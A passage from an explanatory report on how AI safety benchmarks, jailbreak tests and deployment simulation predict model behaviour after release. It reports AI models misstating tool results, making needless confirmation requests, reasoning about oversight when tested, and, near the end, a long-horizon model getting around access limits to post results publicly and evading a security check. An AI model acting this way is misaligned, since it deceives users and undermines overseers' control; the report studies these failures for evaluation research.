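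As with a fixed list, 1,600 passes give no direct evidence about video, but the gap is easy to see and to fill. Adding video as a fifth carrier would require an array of at least 20 formats.

The tester also has to judge which features should make no difference. A claimed role makes no difference at the pharmacy because anybody can type "I'm her doctor". If the pharmacy gave doctors verified accounts, the role would determine which records the assistant could show. The assistant should answer a customer's permitted question when it arrives as a phone transcript, but it should probably ignore the same words in a web page it reads. Both are tool output, so the tester has to split that carrier in two.

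In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) took 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that a tester could check 29 of them by sending prompts. SORRY-Bench, a fixed list of harmful requests, had a relevant item for only 17 of those 29. This supports starting an evaluation from a statement of what the model should do, because a list can cover the right subject without testing the claim.

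They then wrote 1,836 rewordings of 97 requests from that list and sent each one to both models. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with the reworded one. Three researchers checked each case and could confirm in only 19 that the rewording had kept the harmful intent and the model had complied. Their check lowered the measured failure rate from 8.5% to 0.5% of the 3,672 replies. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers checked only the flagged cases and the judges may have missed others.

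The 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. That count depends on how one reads the claims. One claim, from a passage on the social bias benchmark BBQ, is that Claude Opus 4.8 does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues counted a list of offensive terms as a counterexample, but Anthropic could reply that the claim described only the model's answers to BBQ.

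Correct outcomes can also be hard to define. A program can easily search each of the pharmacy assistant's replies for an invented medicine, but the reply "I can't discuss Mr Novak's heart tablets" names no medicine and still reveals that he has a heart condition. The tester could add illnesses to the search, but would then have to decide whether the assistant may even confirm that Mr Novak is a customer. Feng and colleagues' programs are similarly limited, because each checks for the harm that its task specifies and would not detect a different one.

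Programs help less when the harm depends on the quality of an answer. If a customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, a refusal may be the wrong outcome, and a confident answer is harmful only if it is false. A pharmacist would have to decide what counts as a safe reply to each question, and two pharmacists might disagree.

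## Can a benchmark be renewed instead of replaced?

A benchmark can largely be renewed if the aim is to rank models. The people who run it can hide its items or write new ones, and every laboratory can still take the same test. In two experiments, newly generated versions of a test ranked models in nearly the same order. Renewal has done less to test new input formats, because new items mostly use formats that somebody had already chosen. Both experiments also used items chosen for their effect on the scores, so their failure rates are poor estimates of how often a model fails on anything else.

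### Hidden, regenerated and adaptive tests

Suppose the library publishes its 200 requests, and a year later every assistant on the market passes them, perhaps because developers trained on them. The library could keep a second list secret. It could write a new list every year and retire the old one. Or it could pay a tester to question each assistant separately and adapt the requests to its replies.

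A secret list may not stay secret after its first use. Most commercial models run on their developers' servers, so a developer receives every test prompt and could store it. Google DeepMind is piloting a way to prevent this with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others. According to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*, the set-up hides the prompts from Google, and hides from the testers a Gemini model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders still can't check a secret list for mistakes. Golchin and Wetter could count AdvBench's near-duplicates only because the list is public.

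If the library writes a new list every year, it can publish the old ones for criticism, but it will struggle to compare scores across years. Suppose last year's assistant failed 3% of last year's list and this year's assistant fails 5% of the new one. The new assistant may be worse, or the new list may be harder. The library can find out by running last year's assistant on the new list, provided that assistant is still available. If the old assistant fails 8%, the new one is an improvement.

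A test that adapts to each model has a different problem. Its results are hard to compare across models, because each model receives different requests and possibly a different number of attempts. One solution is to measure the effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably. That figure applies only to determined attackers.

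| | Novelty | Comparison over time | Cost | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret list | High until developers can log the prompts | Easy, because the items stay the same | Low once the list exists | Poor |
| Regenerated list | High for items, but formats depend on the generator | Needs old models, or some items common to both versions | Moderate, because people must check each version | Good if the owner publishes retired versions |
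| Adaptive test | High, and can include unplanned formats | Needs the same method and budget each time | High, because each model needs its own search | Outsiders can inspect the method but may not be able to repeat a result |

### How SSP-Bench makes new items

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that generates tests of safety, over-refusal, privacy and factual accuracy. Its safety items draw partly on a public database of real incidents involving AI and algorithms, so the evidence of harm comes from outside the models. A language model chooses subtopics that earlier rounds did not cover, looks up relevant incidents and writes candidate requests. The system also makes reworded versions with the same aim. Automatic checks then reject candidates that fall outside the subject of the old benchmark, lack support for their label or are badly written.

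Three small open models answer each candidate. The system discards any candidate that all three pass or all three fail, because it doesn't distinguish between them. It also uses the results to guide the next round. Eight rounds produced 4,656 safety candidates.

A larger group of models then answers all the candidates, and an algorithm picks the final 1,768. It gives most weight to separability, the degree to which an item divides the models. If a share $p$ of the models responds safely to an item, its separability is

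$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do, and zero when all or none do. The algorithm also favours items that are difficult, unlike the old benchmark's items and unlike one another. The models that receive the published scores take no part in this selection.

Two people labelled 200 of the final safety items, chosen at random, as safe, unsafe or borderline. They agreed on 93.5% of the items and gave opposite labels (safe and unsafe) to only two.

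### How far do the rankings change?

Deniz and colleagues compared the new rankings with those of aiXamine, a static benchmark that Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil had also helped to build. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For aiXamine's overall safety score, τ was −0.016, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

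That score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether a content filter would flag its replies. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670 (95% interval 0.478 to 0.841), so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order. The static refusal tests therefore ranked models fairly well, and most of the disagreement came from averaging unlike tests.

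Five Qwen 3.5 models also account for much of the near-zero τ. They had the five lowest static scores of the 24 models but ranked between third and sixth on the new test. For the other 19 models, τ is about 0.26, calculated from the published scores. For ten models that HELM Safety also covers, none of them from Qwen, τ was 0.467 for aiXamine's average and 0.600 for HELM's.

The scores changed much more than the refusal rankings. Llama 3.3 70B responded safely to 93.8% of the static items and 51.7% of the new ones, while Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 fell only from 96.9% to 93.2%. Across all 24 models, scores spanned 14.1 points on the static items and 47.7 points on the new ones.

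However, these absolute rates are unreliable. A second judge, LlamaGuard 4, rated an average of 96.0% of the same replies safe, against 75.1% for the main judge. The paper's own figures also conflict. Gemma 3 27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although both figures supposedly come from the same judge. The lower figure would move it from the middle of the ranking to the bottom, so the rankings may also be unreliable.

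Three independent runs of the generator agreed closely, with an average τ of 0.93. Repeated items don't explain this agreement, because the average safety item was at a distance of 0.41 from its nearest neighbour in another run, and the system treats items as near-duplicates only when the distance is below 0.05.

### Does choosing items distort the failure rate?

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose three criteria for a good safety benchmark. It should be effective, drawing unsafe replies from many models. It should separate models, which they measure as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. And it should be diverse, covering many harmful aims and exposing failures on many of them.

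Zhang and colleagues built a large pool of altered requests from 200 HarmBench items and used several methods to select sets of 500 from it. They tested each set on the same ten models, none of which they had used to choose the items.

| Selection method | Average attack success rate | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Most successful against four other models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
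| Most successful for each harmful aim in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Selection alone raised the average rate by 28.7 points, but it also reduced the number of model pairs the test could separate from 39 to 32, out of 45. When nearly every item succeeds against nearly every model, the scores crowd near the top, much as they crowd near the bottom on a saturated test.

Renewal changed the rankings less than it changed the rates. When Zhang and colleagues built a new version without any of the old items, τ between the two rankings was 0.822, meaning four of the 45 pairs changed places. Across five changes to the set-up, including that one, τ averaged 0.893.

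Choosing items that separate models well, as SSP-Bench does, is better for ranking. Its selected safety items put 94.2% of model pairs more than one point apart, compared with 85.2% for random selections of the same size. But the measured failure rate still depends on which items are chosen. Suppose assistants fail 1% of the time on 900 of a library's 1,000 candidate requests, and half the time on the other 100. The average failure rate is 5.9%, but a test made of only those 100 requests, the most informative ones, would give a rate of 50%.

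A benchmark could report both figures if its owner kept a random sample of candidates alongside the selected ones. The owner would have to draw the sample before filtering by difficulty, because filtering with three small models has already removed many easy items from SSP-Bench's pool. Even that sample would represent only what the generator writes, which may be quite different from what patrons send.

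### What MLCommons hides and what it has published

According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons split a single pool of prompts into AILuminate's practice set and its secret official set. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. Its *Technical Users* page says developers can use the practice set to adjust their products, and that the set should give broadly the same results as the official test.

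A product that had memorised the practice prompts would do worse on the secret official ones, so comparing the two scores can reveal memorisation. It can't reveal that a product has learned only to recognise the style of AILuminate prompts, since both sets share that style. Unsafe replies rose sharply when Galisai and colleagues restyled AILuminate requests, which suggests that this weakness is real.

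MLCommons has also begun to renew the prompts. In April 2026 it announced a Prompt Stewardship System meant to supply new ones continually. MLCommons (2026) says that continual renewal requires scientifically defensible measures of quality and coverage, a broad group of contributors, and records that an auditor can check.

A separate MLCommons test measures how much scores fall under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the Resilience Gap as

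$$\text{gap} = \text{safe rate on ordinary prompts} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

MLCommons added publicly known jailbreaks to prompts from the practice set and used the same hazard categories and judge to score models with and without the jailbreaks. It reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack and that safety scores fell by an average of 19.81%. For five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.27%.

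The judge missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those error rates were the same with and without attacks, the measured gap would be just over half the true one, so a measured gap of 19.8 points would mean a true gap of about 37. If the judge raised more false alarms on the odd replies that attacks can produce, the true gap could be smaller than the measured one. MLCommons itself considers the judge unfit for high-stakes decisions.

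Outsiders can check little of this. MLCommons tested only models with openly available weights and withheld their names. It also keeps the exact attacks secret to prevent misuse. It planned a version 1.0 with named results for early 2026, but still describes the test as a draft in its overview of AILuminate.

### New items or new formats?

A generator produces the formats its designers ask for. SSP-Bench is deliberately conservative, because its checks keep new items within the scope of the old benchmark. Its novelty measure may also underrate new formats. It compares how a language model represents two texts, and Broomfield and colleagues accept close representations as evidence that the texts mean the same thing. A change of format that preserves meaning should therefore score low on novelty, while an ordinary English request about a new subject should score high.

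SSP-Bench does vary wording, and 938 of its 1,768 safety items are altered versions of other requests. The static refusal tests predicted the ranking of models on the altered items ($\tau = 0.735$) as well as on the rest ($\tau = 0.732$), so the researchers seem to have learned little about the models from these alterations that they couldn't have learned from plainer items.

The privacy part of SSP-Bench varies the form of a request much more. It puts the same kinds of invented personal details into six types of task, and the average share of replies that leaked them ranged from 14.9% for one type to 93.9% for another. The researchers wrote the six types in advance, and a new run changes the names and addresses without adding new types.

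New items alone also would not extend a single-message benchmark to longer conversations. Cisco (2026) reports that attack success rates differed between single messages and longer conversations by as much as 35 points in one direction and 55 in the other, depending on the model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from finding gaps in public tests. But HarmBench and AILuminate do use single messages, and new single-message items can't show how a model responds to the fifth message in a conversation.

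People can choose to add formats when they renew a benchmark. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists ordinary safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and jailbreak tests in English with text and images, and someone had to choose each of these. A generator could take its formats from an explicit list of features, as in a test derived from the task, and then write new items for each format.

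### Why few developers maintain their benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. All five knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his. He treats a prompt as spoiled once he has shared it, and estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

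Developers didn't maintain their benchmarks mainly because they lacked time, money and incentive. One had intended to maintain his but never found out whether anybody was using it. Another worked on mental health, where new data are hard to obtain. He had also needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get clinical experts to agree on what was harmful, and a new version could require much of that work again.

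The developers in industry had fresher material, including user logs and feedback, and tested their own products privately with it instead of using published benchmarks. Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own professional networks, and five people are too few to show how common any of this is. The interviews are better evidence of what hinders maintenance than of how many benchmarks people have abandoned.

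Automatic generation reduces the work of writing new items, but people still have to check them. SSP-Bench's two annotators read about one in nine of its safety items, and each new version would need a similar check.

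## How well do test results predict behaviour after release?

Tests built from real conversations predict the more common kinds of misbehaviour moderately well. When OpenAI replayed old conversations with its new models, it usually predicted the right direction for behaviours that became much more or much less common, but its forecasts of the rates were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. There is far less evidence about static harm datasets, because OpenAI did not include one in the comparison. OpenAI also measured how often models gave bad replies, not how much harm those replies did.

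### How deployment simulation works

Suppose the library wants to replace its assistant and has kept a year of conversations with the old one. In one of them, a patron asks about opening hours and then asks whether her neighbour has returned a gardening book. A tester can remove everything after that question, including the old assistant's reply, and have the new assistant answer instead. No patron sees the new reply. After replaying many conversations this way, the tester can count how often the new assistant would have revealed a loan.

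This is deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their procedure, published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
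3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each tracked behaviour and calculate the share of replies that the judge flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results.

Safety testers rarely check a forecast against what happens after release. A forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can be compared with the rate in real use. A 98% refusal rate on a fixed list can't be checked this way because it covers only the prompts on that list.

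The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

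The sample contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models directly, and the coding agent Codex. It also excludes every conversation with a file attachment, because the researchers' software could not process them. The study therefore provides little evidence about some of the input formats most likely to cause problems, such as uploaded documents and probably photographs.

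OpenAI also graded its own models, using GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the judge's errors. If the judge misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true one. False alarms could also account for much of a very low rate, such as the 3.7 replies per 100,000 that the judge flagged for self-harm. Close agreement between the two rates is good evidence that the replay resembled real use, but weaker evidence that either rate is correct.

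### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used to assess new models. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content over three launches, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Both missed a rise in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

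Three of the difficult prompts' six misses on large changes were ties, all on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 remaining large changes and the difficult prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as good as tossing a coin. A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so the totals of 20 and 16 correct out of 27 are a better guide to how much to trust a forecast.

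Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
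| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was very accurate. A developer who assumed no change would have expected 65 false reports about tools per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 207. The last forecast was 21 times too low and well below GPT-5.2's rate, even though the actual rate more than tripled.

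The simulation came closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The researchers' main test scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of bad replies. This test found no overall improvement on assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). A few common behaviours dominate the score, and the simulation's large loss on invented facts almost exactly cancels its large gain on false reports about tools. The result therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is useless, but it doesn't support the claim that its rates are better in general.

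OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. But invented facts are about 70 times as common as extremist content, so any forecast that is roughly right about which behaviours are common will have a high correlation. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The paper's median error is 1.5-fold, meaning that a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4.

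The simulation was a better predictor than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly inevitable, because assuming no change works best when little changes. Still, a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants warning of large changes.

The timing of the forecasts also affects how much the results prove. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and these did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the estimates from difficult prompts (p = 0.13). After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the estimates from difficult prompts, and still beat them narrowly (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected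 an error that had weakened those estimates. The researchers had already seen the outcomes when they made this correction, and they say readers shouldn't treat the result as confirmatory. They also corrected an error in the previous rates that had favoured their own method.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. A perfect replay would have reproduced the rates in real use, so any difference came from the simulated conditions. These conditions caused the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from the live product. They have since fixed this, but the fix still has to be tested on a later release.

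OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the simulation "still experimental" and acknowledges biases that are sometimes significant.

### How close was the comparison to a static harm dataset?

As with a static harm dataset, OpenAI sends the same set of difficult prompts to each model and reports the share of acceptable replies. Unlike AdvBench's requests, these prompts are private and come from real conversations. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and the error rates don't represent average use.

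OpenAI introduced the difficult set because its older standard test had become saturated. It said that its recent models were close to perfect on that test and that the results no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Williams and colleagues argue that the new set is a strong rival to the simulation because its prompts at least come from real use. A saturated public list would probably have predicted less, but they didn't test one, although they could have compared scores from the StrongREJECT-based jailbreak test that OpenAI used until GPT-5.4 with the same rates in real use.

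The difficult prompts do provide two examples of a perfect score that poorly predicted behaviour after release. The extremism set produced no failures from GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, while the failure rate in use went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The earlier rates are based on only a few replies, but the test would have missed the change even if they were based on more. GPT-5.4 also passed every difficult prompt on non-violent wrongdoing. From that score, the researchers' formula predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

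Part of the problem was the formula for converting scores into rates. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the extremism scores were identical for all three models. A formula based on more releases might make the same fixed test more useful.

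A fixed test can also raise a false alarm. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies permit such translation.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, just as a driver may check the mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. Because of this evaluation awareness, a score may describe only how the model behaves under test.

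Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also had a judge check the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying) for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another judge looked for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader would reward.

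| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
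| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations looked much more like real use than the constructed tests did. The model often called something a test for simple reasons, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a typical test name. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

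A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the items in a mathematics exam as a test, but it reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them. The figures in the first column therefore overstate how often awareness is likely to matter.

The other two measures are closer to the real concern. The researchers also had a judge rate, from 0 to 100, how much the model's reasoning about oversight affected its decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.05 in the simulation. The judge inferred this influence from the model's written reasoning. A stronger experiment would give the model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare its behaviour.

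The comparison didn't include any lists of harmful requests, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often models recognise AdvBench or HarmBench as tests. Two hundred isolated questions about neighbours' loans would look more artificial than a conversation that began with a question about opening hours. But a model trained to refuse may respond to both in the same way, in which case recognising the test wouldn't change its score.

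### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Only a developer has recent conversations with its own product. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) created a public alternative, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three new models and compared the results with real use.

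Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see private conversations or a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

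Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates in WildChat and in real use, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but it would not help a regulator decide whether a rate was 5 or 50 per 100,000.

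For six behaviours connected with agents, such as false claims about completed work, the multiplicative error was about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used these models for short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared developers by sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and using GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether the responses were misaligned in any way. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973).

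This result supports the use of constructed tests, since one of them, Petri, ranked models in nearly the same order as ordinary conversations did. But it is not clear why the two rankings agree. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that common faults such as inventing facts may dominate Petri's average as well. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The order hardly changed with another judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

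### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A developer without conversations to replay can still combine a test score with an estimate of what people ask for. Yu and colleagues propose a simple calculation for each kind of content:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real messages}.$$

Suppose the library assistant discloses private information in response to 10% of requests about other people's loans and 1% of requests for staff members' home addresses. If 1 message in 1,000 asks about other people's loans and 1 in 100,000 asks for an address, the library should expect 100 loan disclosures and 0.1 address disclosures per million messages. The expected numbers differ a thousandfold because loan requests are 100 times as common and the assistant fails on them 10 times as often.

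Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They take the model's refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the message shares from WildChat. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the numbers beside them.

| Kind of content | Failure rate × share of messages, as printed | Printed result | Correct product | Result with the appendix's refusal rates |
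|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.022 × 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.049 × 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.194 × 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.152 × 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The appendix gives a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence and extremism, the reverse of the main table. The researchers seem to have swapped the refusal rates and the results between the two rows of the main table, but left the shares of messages in place. The error reverses their main example, because sexual content is the larger exposure by a factor of nearly ten. Their general argument still holds, because the corrected results differ by a factor of about 1,000, while the failure rates differ by a factor of only nine.

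The calculation assumes that real requests are as likely to cause a failure as the test requests in the same category, which may not be true. Most people who ask for sexual content may want something much milder than the benchmark's requests, or something the developer permits. WildChat's users also volunteered to share their conversations, so they may ask for different things from users in general. Yu and colleagues offer the results as rough illustrations and haven't checked them against the failure rates of any released model.

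Frequency also doesn't measure severity, so Yu and colleagues account for both in a second example, about copyright. They combine a benchmark failure rate, the share of messages that are jailbreaks, the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit, and typical damages to estimate expected damages of about $10,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users. The same inputs imply a lawsuit about every two years, which seems far too often for such a small service. At least one input is probably too high, and the researchers acknowledge that they had to count every jailbreak as a copyright request.

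Their third example shows how much the number of users can affect estimates of harm. In test conversations about teenage suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers concerned used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. A health agency could reasonably use the burden estimate to decide where to act first, but the failure rates are more useful to a parent choosing between the two products.

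### What old conversations leave out

A developer who replays a million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million. A service that handles 100 million messages a day would have ten such failures daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its simulation at failures that happen about once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower that limit slowly, for the same reason that a longer fixed list does.

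New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to rule out. The researchers found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they calculate that any new kind should have been rarer than about one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that their automated search finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that the search works is that it would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers already knew about the trick when they ran the search.

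For rare and severe misuse, the developer could sample more heavily from the conversations where it is most likely. Suppose 1% of the library's conversations mention another patron, and the new assistant reveals a loan in 2% of those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about two disclosures. A sample of 5,000 from the relevant 1% would contain about 100, and multiplying the 2% rate by 1% would give the overall rate of 0.02%. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future work. It works only if the tester can tell in advance which conversations are risky, and if the old conversations contain the misuse.

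Old conversations may not contain the kinds of misuse a new model will face, because people who want to misuse a model adapt to what it can do, and these conversations record what they tried on its predecessor. The simulation also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how somebody would build on the new model's answers over several messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they measured average rates, and someone trying to break the safeguards may behave very differently from the average user.

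New products cause the same difficulty. If the library's assistant starts accepting photographs, the old conversations will have no photographs to replay. A tester working from a list of input formats could add some in advance. The four GPT-5 releases were only months apart and served similar users, so the small errors from changes in what people asked don't show that the method would stay accurate after a major new feature.

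How often a released model shows a given behaviour can change over time. Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between successive releases, although the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI adjusts its products after launch, which may explain part of the variation. A single failure rate for a model is therefore a simplification, even when the developer measures it in real use.

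### Agents and the failures found in use

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. They gave that model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, and examples of earlier tool results.

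To check the realism, they asked a model to pick the real record from a pair. The model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when it had all of it. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar when they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks. These results are good evidence that the imitation works, but they don't show that a forecast for a new model later proved right.

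Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to estimate how often the model would misbehave in internal work. It estimated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. Misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model designed to work alone for long periods had behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it got around its access limits and posted the results on a public site. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Earlier models had usually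 stopped when they met such barriers.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole task. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as minor. At the time of the post in July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier.

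OpenAI concedes in the post, unusually directly for a developer, that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The post is weaker evidence against static harm datasets in particular. OpenAI doesn't identify the evaluations that missed the failures or say whether deployment simulation was among them. A list of harmful requests would have had little chance of catching the failures, since nobody made a harmful request. The public posting happened while OpenAI was testing how well the model could do a research task, so a test can reveal a failure it was not designed to find.

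OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. Developers need to establish this kind of link between scores and outcomes, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

### From flagged replies to recorded harm

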